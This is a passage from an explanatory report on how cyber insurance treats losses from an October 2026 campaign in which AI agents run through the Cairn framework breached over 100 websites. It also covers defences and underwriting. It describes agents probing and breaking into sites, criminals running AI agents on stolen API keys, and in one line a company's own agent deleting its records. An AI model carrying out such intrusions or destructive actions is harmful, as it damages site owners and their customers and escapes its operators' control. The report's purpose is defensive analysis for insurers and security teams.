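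So far, the broadest exclusions have mostly appeared outside cyber insurance. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy language for much of the US market, released generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage and similar claims against a business. Salangsang reports that major insurers had also sought regulators' approval for absolute exclusions in policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies.

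Within cyber insurance, the discussion is about narrower clauses. Jenny Soubra of the insurance data company Verisk told Reuters that one possible target was an event in which a single AI model or platform contributed to losses at many organisations. Another possible target was a costly decision by an agent working as designed, which some insurers might not regard as a cyber event.

A clause about a shared platform would need careful drafting. It would presumably be meant to limit losses when a popular AI service fails or is compromised. But read literally, it could also apply to the October campaign, because one platform, Cairn, contributed to break-ins at more than 100 companies. The victims did not depend on Cairn and may never have heard of it. An insurer could avoid this problem by limiting the clause to AI services that its customers use.

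Brokers object most strongly to exclusions much broader than this. On 15 October, four days before the campaign became public, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Insurance Journal, 16 October 2026). He said Marsh wanted to discuss how AI changes customers' exposure and how losses might accumulate, and noted that there had been very few claims.

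Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said on the same call that AI risks fell into two groups. Some build on existing dangers, and he thought it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of such losses. Others expose gaps in existing products, which insurers could fill by adapting those products. He was open to the idea of a third group, unique to AI, but was not certain it existed.

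The October campaign illustrates his point about causes. The agents broke in, but a person chose the kind of target, and the website's owner may have left a weakness unfixed. If a policy excluded losses "arising from AI", the owner and the insurer could argue about whether the agents' part in the breach was enough for the exclusion to apply.

Insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so they would also need evidence that agents took part, which the victim's logs may not provide. In October the proof came from control panels that the hacker had left open. Under a broad exclusion, two shops with identical losses could get different results because only one of the hackers left such evidence. The exclusion would also remove more cover each year if criminals' use of AI kept growing. Aon has forecast that generative AI will play a part in nearly 20% of cyberattacks by 2027, according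 to Claims Journal.

Marsh has a commercial interest in wide cover because its clients buy the insurance. But its argument against a broad exclusion is sound for attacks like October's, which used a new tool to cause a familiar kind of loss. The accumulation argument better supports a narrow exclusion for failures of a shared AI service. The lack of claims that Doyle mentioned supports both sides, because it suggests that the danger may be small but also explains why insurers find it hard to price.

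There is little sign that insurers were refusing claims on these grounds. In April, Assured (2026), a London agency that underwrites cyber policies on insurers' behalf, knew of no insurer that had denied a cyber claim because AI was involved.

### How the victims might fare

None of the victims' policies is public, so the following cases are illustrations of how a typical policy might apply.

**A site run by a vendor.** Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor operated. Many policies pay to investigate a suspected breach, so a company in this position need not wait for proof. Cover depends mainly on whether the policy's definition of the policyholder's "computer system" includes systems that a vendor runs under contract. If it does, the break-in triggers the policy as usual. Otherwise, the company may still have cover for claims over its own customers'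 data, or for sales lost because a supplier's system failed.

The vendor may have its own cyber policy. If its client sues, it may also turn to its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers claims that its professional work was faulty. AI exclusions are becoming more common in errors and omissions policies. An absolute exclusion, which bars any claim resulting from the use of AI "in any form", might apply even if only the hacker used AI. The vendor could therefore be insured for its own repair costs but not for its client's lawsuit over the same break-in.

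SharkNinja said that the hacker reached a separate site with only product support information. This would still count as unauthorised access, but the insurer would pay nothing if investigation and repair cost less than the retention. The company would have good reason to tell its insurer promptly anyway, because late notice could complicate a claim if investigators later found that the hacker had gone further.

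Suppose agents break into an online shop and the hacker steals its customers' card details. The shop loses $900,000 in all, and its cyber policy has a $5 million limit and a $25,000 retention. The table leaves out any other sublimits, such as one on charges from card networks, and subtracts the retention from the covered loss.

| What the policy provides about AI | Insurer pays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|
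| Nothing | $875,000 | $25,000 |
| An endorsement confirming cover for AI attacks | $875,000 | $25,000 |
| A $250,000 sublimit on bills from stolen AI accounts | $875,000 | $25,000 |
| A $500,000 sublimit on all AI-related losses, including attackers' use of AI | $475,000 | $425,000 |
| An exclusion of all AI-related losses, including attackers' use of AI | $0 | $900,000 |

The first three policies give the same result because the shop's loss comes from unauthorised access, not from a stolen AI account. The $500,000 figure follows an example from Salangsang, who warns that $5 million of cover might pay only that much for an AI claim. The shop's payout depends on whether the sublimit applies to AI that attackers use or only to AI that the shop uses itself.

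Coverage also depends on when the customer discovers the breach, because cyber policies generally apply to incidents first discovered during their term. The October hacker seemed to want lasting access first and money later, so a shop could be breached under one policy and discover it under the next. If the shop's policy renewed on 1 January 2027 and it discovered the breach in March, the 2027 terms would normally apply, including any AI exclusion added at renewal. Some policies also exclude incidents that began before a stated date.

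### Attacks backed by a state

Insurers commonly exclude war and some cyberattacks by governments, because a hostile state could cause more damage than the industry can pay for. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. Insurers can write broader exclusions, but they still have to connect the attack to a state.

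The October hacker's use of Chinese does not tie the breaches to a government. People in many countries speak Chinese, most of them do not work for a government, and an attacker can choose a language to mislead investigators. Snorre Fagerland saw financial motives and no obvious state sponsorship, which fits the hacker's choice of shops with working payment systems. Even if investigators later tied the hacker to a government, an exclusion limited to attacks that impair a country's ability to function would probably not apply to break-ins at a hundred commercial websites.

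Another Chinese-language campaign, which became public in August and involved Taiwan, shows how difficult attribution can be. The security firm Dream Security analysed an archive from the attack, including its language, but no second firm had confirmed a link to a specific Chinese state body. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* considered a state operation, a contractor close to the state, and an attacker posing as Chinese. It favoured a contractor or a patriotic hacker acting independently, but could not rule out state sponsorship. An insurer might suspect a government on this evidence but would struggle to prove one was responsible.

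### Bills from stolen AI accounts

A company can also lose money when criminals use its AI account to attack someone else, because the company is billed for the usage. Researchers at Bitsight, which sells security ratings and threat intelligence, studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. They found a tool called MONST3R-AI for sale on a restricted forum. The buyer enters AI account keys stolen from customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending cap and gives the tool's AI agent a list of targets.

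Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. It expects less skilled criminals to adopt the method. Mentions of AI agents and related topics rose 67% on the forums, but Hinton (2026) notes in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* that this measures discussion, not attacks. Nobody has reported that the October hacker used stolen keys to run the campaign.

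LLMjacking is the criminal use of large language models at someone else's expense. The security firm Sysdig, which named the practice in 2024, estimated that a victim could face charges of more than $46,000 a day, or over $100,000 for the most expensive models. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the insurer QBE had set sublimits for these losses of about $250,000 on a $5 million policy. At Sysdig's rates, that coverage would run out in about five and a half days, or two and a half for the most expensive models.

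The whole October campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens. If all of it had been charged to a single stolen key, the key's owner would have faced a bill smaller than many retentions and would probably have recovered nothing. The sublimit matters to companies that have high spending caps or take days to notice unusual charges.

Cover is less clear for charges run up with a stolen AI key than for a website break-in. The thief uses a genuine key on the AI provider's computers and may never enter the owner's network while using it. Coalition offers "service fraud" cover for direct losses when criminals run up charges on a customer's cloud and internet services, though a sublimit may apply. A buyer would need to check that this cover includes AI services and treats usage charges as a direct loss.

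Beazley had also proposed limits on some AI-related losses, but said in April that it was still developing them and that they were not yet in active policies. Life Insurance International's summary of the Financial Times report describes the two insurers' plans as new restrictions on payouts, including for regulatory penalties linked to AI. Assured saw the sublimits as a clarification, because most cyber policies did not explicitly cover LLMjacking. Both readings can be right, because a $250,000 sublimit adds cover for a customer whose old policy would not have paid, but reduces it for one whose policy would have paid up to the full limit.

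### CyberCube's blank grid

On 1 September 2026 CyberCube announced a report, *Machine State of Mind*, with a grid for working out which policies would pay for which AI losses. The grid sets six families of AI event against eleven types of policy, including cyber, crime, technology errors and omissions, property, general liability and standalone AI cover. The examples below come from Hinton, except for the last, which is a general description.

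| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or trains its AI breaks the law or someone's rights | Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | A person relies on false or harmful output | Invented citations in a Deloitte Australia report |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a harmful decision | An Air Canada chatbot's invented refund |
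| AI physical perils | The AI injures someone or damages property | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Adversarial exploitation | Someone uses AI as a weapon | The deepfake video call at Arup |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or service fails or is compromised | An outage affecting every user of one model |

CyberCube left all 66 squares blank. It asks each organisation to mark them "covered", "silent or unclear" or "excluded" based on its own policies, because the answers depend on an insurer's willingness to take a risk, its technical ability and its policy language. As the card-data example shows, two shops' policies could treat the same kind of AI-driven break-in differently.

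The October campaign falls mainly under adversarial exploitation, so most victims need to check how their cyber insurance treats that category. A vendor like the one in the Cummins case also needs to check its technology errors and omissions cover. The PocketOS loss fits automated decision failure. CyberCube warns that a company's liability policies may pay if its AI harms customers or other outsiders, but its recovery costs may not be covered if the AI harms only the company itself.

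Many organisations would have to mark squares "silent or unclear". According to Hinton, the research institute RAND found that most insurers' filings did not address AI losses. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) reported in September that such silence could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. In a cyber policy, however, silence usually favours a shop whose website was breached by a hacker's agents, because the shop only has to show unauthorised access. A company whose own agent deleted its records cannot show this, so it would need a policy that expressly covers the loss.

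## What defenders should do and what underwriters should check

The security advice published after 19 October is mostly about AI attacks in general, not this campaign. But much of it names Cairn, and most of the recommended measures address something the hacker's agents did.

Snorre Fagerland also warned legitimate security testers, many of whom had left their clients' test results on open panels, a practice Fagerland called "highly problematic". The software makes this mistake easy. For *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the developer slabb (2026) read Cairn's source code and ran a copy with its attack mode off. The panel came without a login, and its whole shared board was readable. A company that hires testers should therefore ask where they will store the results, who can open them and when the testers will delete them.

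On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency believes that best practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Six days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026), which names Cairn among five such frameworks and reports numerous incidents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI then promoted Countershift, its six-step approach to resilience, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

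Both cyber agencies think AI agents exploit old kinds of weakness faster and at more organisations. Their advice is therefore mostly familiar, but owners have less time to follow it.

### Giving attackers less to find

A company can't protect a website it has forgotten. The October agents got into one large company after searching digital records for its less obvious systems. Owners can search for their own forgotten sites in domain registrations and the public logs of website security certificates, then switch off any that nobody needs.

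Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, would go further. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) summarises his case for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the few capabilities that staff need for their jobs. Agents are cheap enough for attackers to use them to search an organisation's old subdomains, custom applications and even archived copies of its website.

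The list of sites should include those that suppliers run. A check limited to Cummins's own servers could have missed the vendor's site. A contract can specify who installs updates, who reads the logs and how quickly the supplier must report a break-in.

Closing public control panels would have addressed the large company's breach more directly, because the flaw was in a panel open to the internet. Outsiders can't easily reach a panel that accepts connections only from a private network, so this restriction helps protect against flaws nobody has discovered yet, which patching can't do.

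Faster patching helps when a fix already exists. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Mirko Zorz, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). In that time, a hacker could run four campaigns as long as the first three weeks of this one. CISA advises organisations to fix the highest-risk flaws first and to consider removing systems they can't patch promptly. A shop can do this with an old plug-in or a test copy of its site, though not with its checkout.

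The separate Cairn campaign that Unit 42 investigated shows why updates are not enough. The attackers got into or took data from 10 of at least 19 organisations, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026). At a standards body, they guessed passwords and overwrote a ballot document in cloud storage that accepted changes without a login. At a US teachers' union, they bypassed a check in account creation and reached more than a million member records. These weaknesses look mostly like mistakes in the organisations' own systems, which a software maker's update might not fix. Unit 42 concluded that careful account management, fewer exposed systems and patching still work.

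CISA also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture. It would make many of the passwords that the October agents collected much less useful, but it would do less about stolen access keys, which programs often use without a person logging in. The open Cairn panels displayed both passwords and keys, so victims need to replace them as well as remove the intruder.

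### Limiting what one breached site can reach

Because some break-ins will succeed anyway, CISA advises organisations to divide their networks and give public-facing systems access only to the internal resources they need. SharkNinja's standalone support site shows the benefit.

Separation does less for an online shop, because the valuable part is often the website itself. An intruder who can change the checkout page can copy card numbers as customers type them, without reaching any other system. If a payment company hosts the card form, the shop's own database has no card numbers to steal. But an intruder could still replace the link to that form with a link to a fake one, so the shop also needs to watch for changes to its pages.

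### Whether 23 hours is enough time to notice

A typical successful break-in took the agents about 23 hours, including the search for a way in. Zeljka Zorz warns that an attacker can then go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes, too fast for a response that relies only on people.

The target can't see all of an agent's search, because the agent can read public records or wait for a model's reply without contacting the site. Agents tend to be noisy when they do contact it, and the NCSC considers current frameworks easy to detect. Martin also reports the agency's warning that future frameworks may put more emphasis on stealth.

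CISA suggests watching for high-volume bursts of activity, which would catch some agents but miss slower ones. *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own* (Hinton, 2026) describes a test by PortSwigger, a maker of website-testing tools, in which an AI agent sent 15,312 requests to a demonstration shop in 59 seconds. Suppose a real shop has 200,000 visits a month and each visit produces 20 requests, so the shop receives about 93 requests a minute. The agent's burst would be nearly 170 times that rate. Spread over 23 hours, the same requests would average 11 a minute and add only 12% to the shop's traffic, which could go unnoticed on a busy evening. To notice slow probing, the shop would have to look for unusual kinds of request, such as repeated failed logins or attempts to open pages that don't exist.

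Somebody also has to be at work to see the alert. If staff watch from nine to five on weekdays and attacks start at random times, about 76% of 23-hour attacks would overlap with working hours, and the rest would fall entirely within a weekend. But the Cairn operations that Unit 42 studied lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and only about 25% of 20-minute attacks would overlap with working hours.

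Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while deciding to take a live system offline takes an hour. A shop can tolerate that delay during a day of probing, but not once the thief is copying data. CISA advises choosing in advance who may act and which containment steps they may take without further approval. The shop should test those steps before it needs them.

The October hacker may have left defenders more time to respond after the break-in. One project in Fagerland's screenshots ended with a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder keep running commands on a site, on the website of a major US retailer. An owner who checked daily for new or changed files might have found it before the hacker tried to make money from it. The insurer would then face a repair bill instead of a claim for stolen card data.

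In the replies Reuters reported, no company said the probing had given it a warning. SharkNinja said it had contained the threat, but that doesn't show when it noticed. An investigator could get better evidence by comparing a victim's logs with the Cairn record of the same attack to see when the first suspicious request arrived, when the first alert followed and how much time was left before the agents got in.

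The failed projects could be just as informative. If many stalled soon after a site began blocking the agents, monitoring probably helped. If the agents ran out of methods to try without being interrupted, the site's basic security probably stopped them. Insurers could also compare breach rates between similar customers with and without overnight monitoring.

### Testing a site with AI agents

Site owners can use agents to attack their own sites before criminals do. The argument for automated testing is that human testers can't keep pace with attackers who can return at any time for about $5 a project, by NorForge's estimate. An annual test doesn't cover a plug-in that the owner installs the following week.

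PortSwigger launched Burp AT for Enterprise on 5 November 2026. A test version had been public since July, so the product wasn't a response to the campaign. Customers can schedule AI agents to test many applications and choose how much human guidance the agents get. In the demonstration Hinton describes, an agent tested an online shop without logging in and found five verified high-severity flaws, one of which could have exposed login details from the shop's database. PortSwigger had built the shop to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many flaws the product would find in an ordinary one.

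An AI agent that tests this fast might disrupt a live shop or reach customers' data. To prevent this, PortSwigger puts the limits outside the AI model. The model plans the test, but it can act only through PortSwigger's tools, which follow fixed rules and contact only the systems the customer has listed. PortSwigger says its agents have never gone outside those limits in testing.

Restricting a testing agent to a list of approved sites protects systems that aren't on the list, but a listed site may still fail under the traffic or because of something the agent tries. A customer can test a copy instead, though the copy may lack the forgotten key or old setting that makes the live site vulnerable. A sensible compromise is to test the copy first and then the live site, slowly and at a quiet time, with someone ready to stop the agent.

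Testing can also find more flaws than staff can fix. Suppose a company tests 40 websites and finds two serious flaws in each, while its staff can fix 20 a month. Fixing the first round would take four months, and monthly tests would keep adding to the list. However, the flaws exist even if the company doesn't test for them, and a criminal's agents may look for them. The company can start with the sites that take payments and wait to retest the others until it has made some repairs.

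In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, an attacker may not care if an agent crashes an online shop, but the shop's security team has to answer for the lost sales.

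Chismon did not think autonomous defensive systems were mature enough to rely on, though NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says defenders can do much to help them reach their potential. His doubt applies more to software that shuts systems down by itself than to PortSwigger's product, which leaves people to review the evidence and choose what to fix. Automated testing is therefore worth buying if a company can already fix the problems the tests find. The safest automatic responses are those that staff can easily reverse, such as blocking a suspicious address for an hour.

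### How underwriters judge security

Underwriters have three main ways to judge an applicant's security. The applicant answers a questionnaire on things such as backups, logins and updates. In an outside scan, the insurer or a contractor examines the applicant's public systems from the internet, usually without trying to break in. In a penetration test, testers try to exploit weaknesses in the applicant's systems.

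| Evidence | What it can show | What it could miss in a case like October's |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Who installs updates, and whether backups exist | A site that the applicant has forgotten |
| Outside scan | Old software and open control panels | Mistakes in the shop's own code, or a supplier's site under another name |
| Penetration test | Whether a tester got in, and how far | Sites outside the test, and flaws that appeared afterwards |

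Cost limits what underwriters can ask of small customers. In the earlier hypothetical example, a premium of about $4,270 left the insurer about $1,700 after claims. The insurer could hardly pay a skilled person to test each applicant for several days with that, but it could afford an automated scan.

Cheaper AI-run tests might change this, but they don't seem to have reached underwriting yet. Lucy Ashall of PortSwigger told Hinton that customers might be using PortSwigger's results in insurance applications but that, as far as the company knew, it had not discussed this with anyone. She thought a confirmed flaw was inherently more serious than a theoretical one.

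A confirmed flaw doesn't necessarily make the customer a worse risk. A shop that found five flaws and fixed them within a week is probably safer than a similar shop that never looked. If underwriters charge more whenever a report lists a flaw, customers will have a reason to avoid testing before renewal. The dates when the customer found, fixed and retested each flaw are more useful than the number of flaws, because they show how long a hacker's agents would have had to exploit each one.

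After the October breaches, an underwriter could also ask the applicant for a list of its public sites, including those run by suppliers, and scan a few that the applicant left out. For a shop that takes cards, the underwriter could ask who can shut down the checkout at night and when they last practised doing so.

### Why confidence is poor evidence

A survey sponsored by RSA, which sells identity security, shows why underwriters should not rely on customers' ratings of themselves. It covered 2,551 security and technology leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees in nine countries. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 49% of respondents who were extremely confident of finding every AI agent in their organisation had experienced an agent-related incident, compared with 17% of the least confident.

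RSA's report gives two explanations. Some companies may have invested in better controls after an incident and become more confident as a result. Others may be more confident than their controls justify. An underwriter should treat the two groups very differently, but both would give the same answer on a questionnaire.

The number of agents might also explain part of the gap. Among organisations with more than 10,000 agents, 65% reported an incident, compared with 19% of those with fewer than 100. If organisations with more agents also tend to be more confident, confidence and incidents would rise together without either causing the other.

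The survey covers companies' own agents, not agents that criminals use to attack from outside, and it can't show how many of these companies a hacker like the one in October could breach. It closed on 17 October, two days before the campaign became public. RSA has a commercial interest in persuading companies to control their agents more closely, although respondents didn't know who sponsored the survey. The questions didn't define "AI agent" or "security incident" or specify a time period, so some respondents may have counted the misuse of a chatbot years ago.

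Even so, RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, sensibly advises underwriters to ask for evidence instead of ratings. His list includes an inventory of agents with a named owner for each, logs of what each agent did, and a tested time for cutting off an agent's access. Only 21.4% of the organisations could fully cut off a compromised agent in under an hour. The same kind of test would be useful against outside attackers, because a company that needs a day to disable its own agent's key may be just as slow to disable a stolen one.

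### What a small online shop can afford

Online shops were the campaign's main targets. Many small ones have no security staff, but several of the most useful measures take more time than money. An owner can delete old test sites and unused plug-ins, turn on automatic updates, and add a passkey or security key to the accounts that control the shop, its hosting and its web address. These steps remove forgotten ways in, fix known flaws and make stolen passwords less useful.

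The next priorities are a card form hosted by a payment company, an alert when the site's files change, and a backup that an intruder on the site can't delete. In the earlier invented example of a break-in with card charges, the insured shop still bore $105,000 of the loss. If these measures cost $3,000 a year, including the owner's time, they would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of such a loss by about three percentage points. The October agents breached about 8% of the sites they attacked, so a reduction that large is plausible for a shop that hackers attack every year, but the spending is harder to justify for a shop they rarely target.

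A small shop probably can't afford overnight monitoring by specialists. PortSwigger designed its enterprise product for security teams and has not published a price. A small shop usually does better to choose a good hosting company or sales platform to handle updates and block obvious bursts of traffic. The owner should ask how many days the provider takes to install an urgent fix.

Outside help may also be scarce when a shop most needs it. On 3 November the head of Norway's National Security Authority, Arne Christian Haugstøyl, warned small businesses to be ready to manage a prolonged cyber emergency themselves. His reason was that the most critical organisations would get much of the available commercial help in a major national incident (Teige, 2026, *Norway’s Cyber Alarm Reaches Workplaces*). A shop can prepare by keeping a paper sheet listing the host's emergency number, the insurer's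 claims line and the steps for closing the checkout. An underwriter can ask to see that sheet and the date of the last test restore from backup, which would take little effort on either side.
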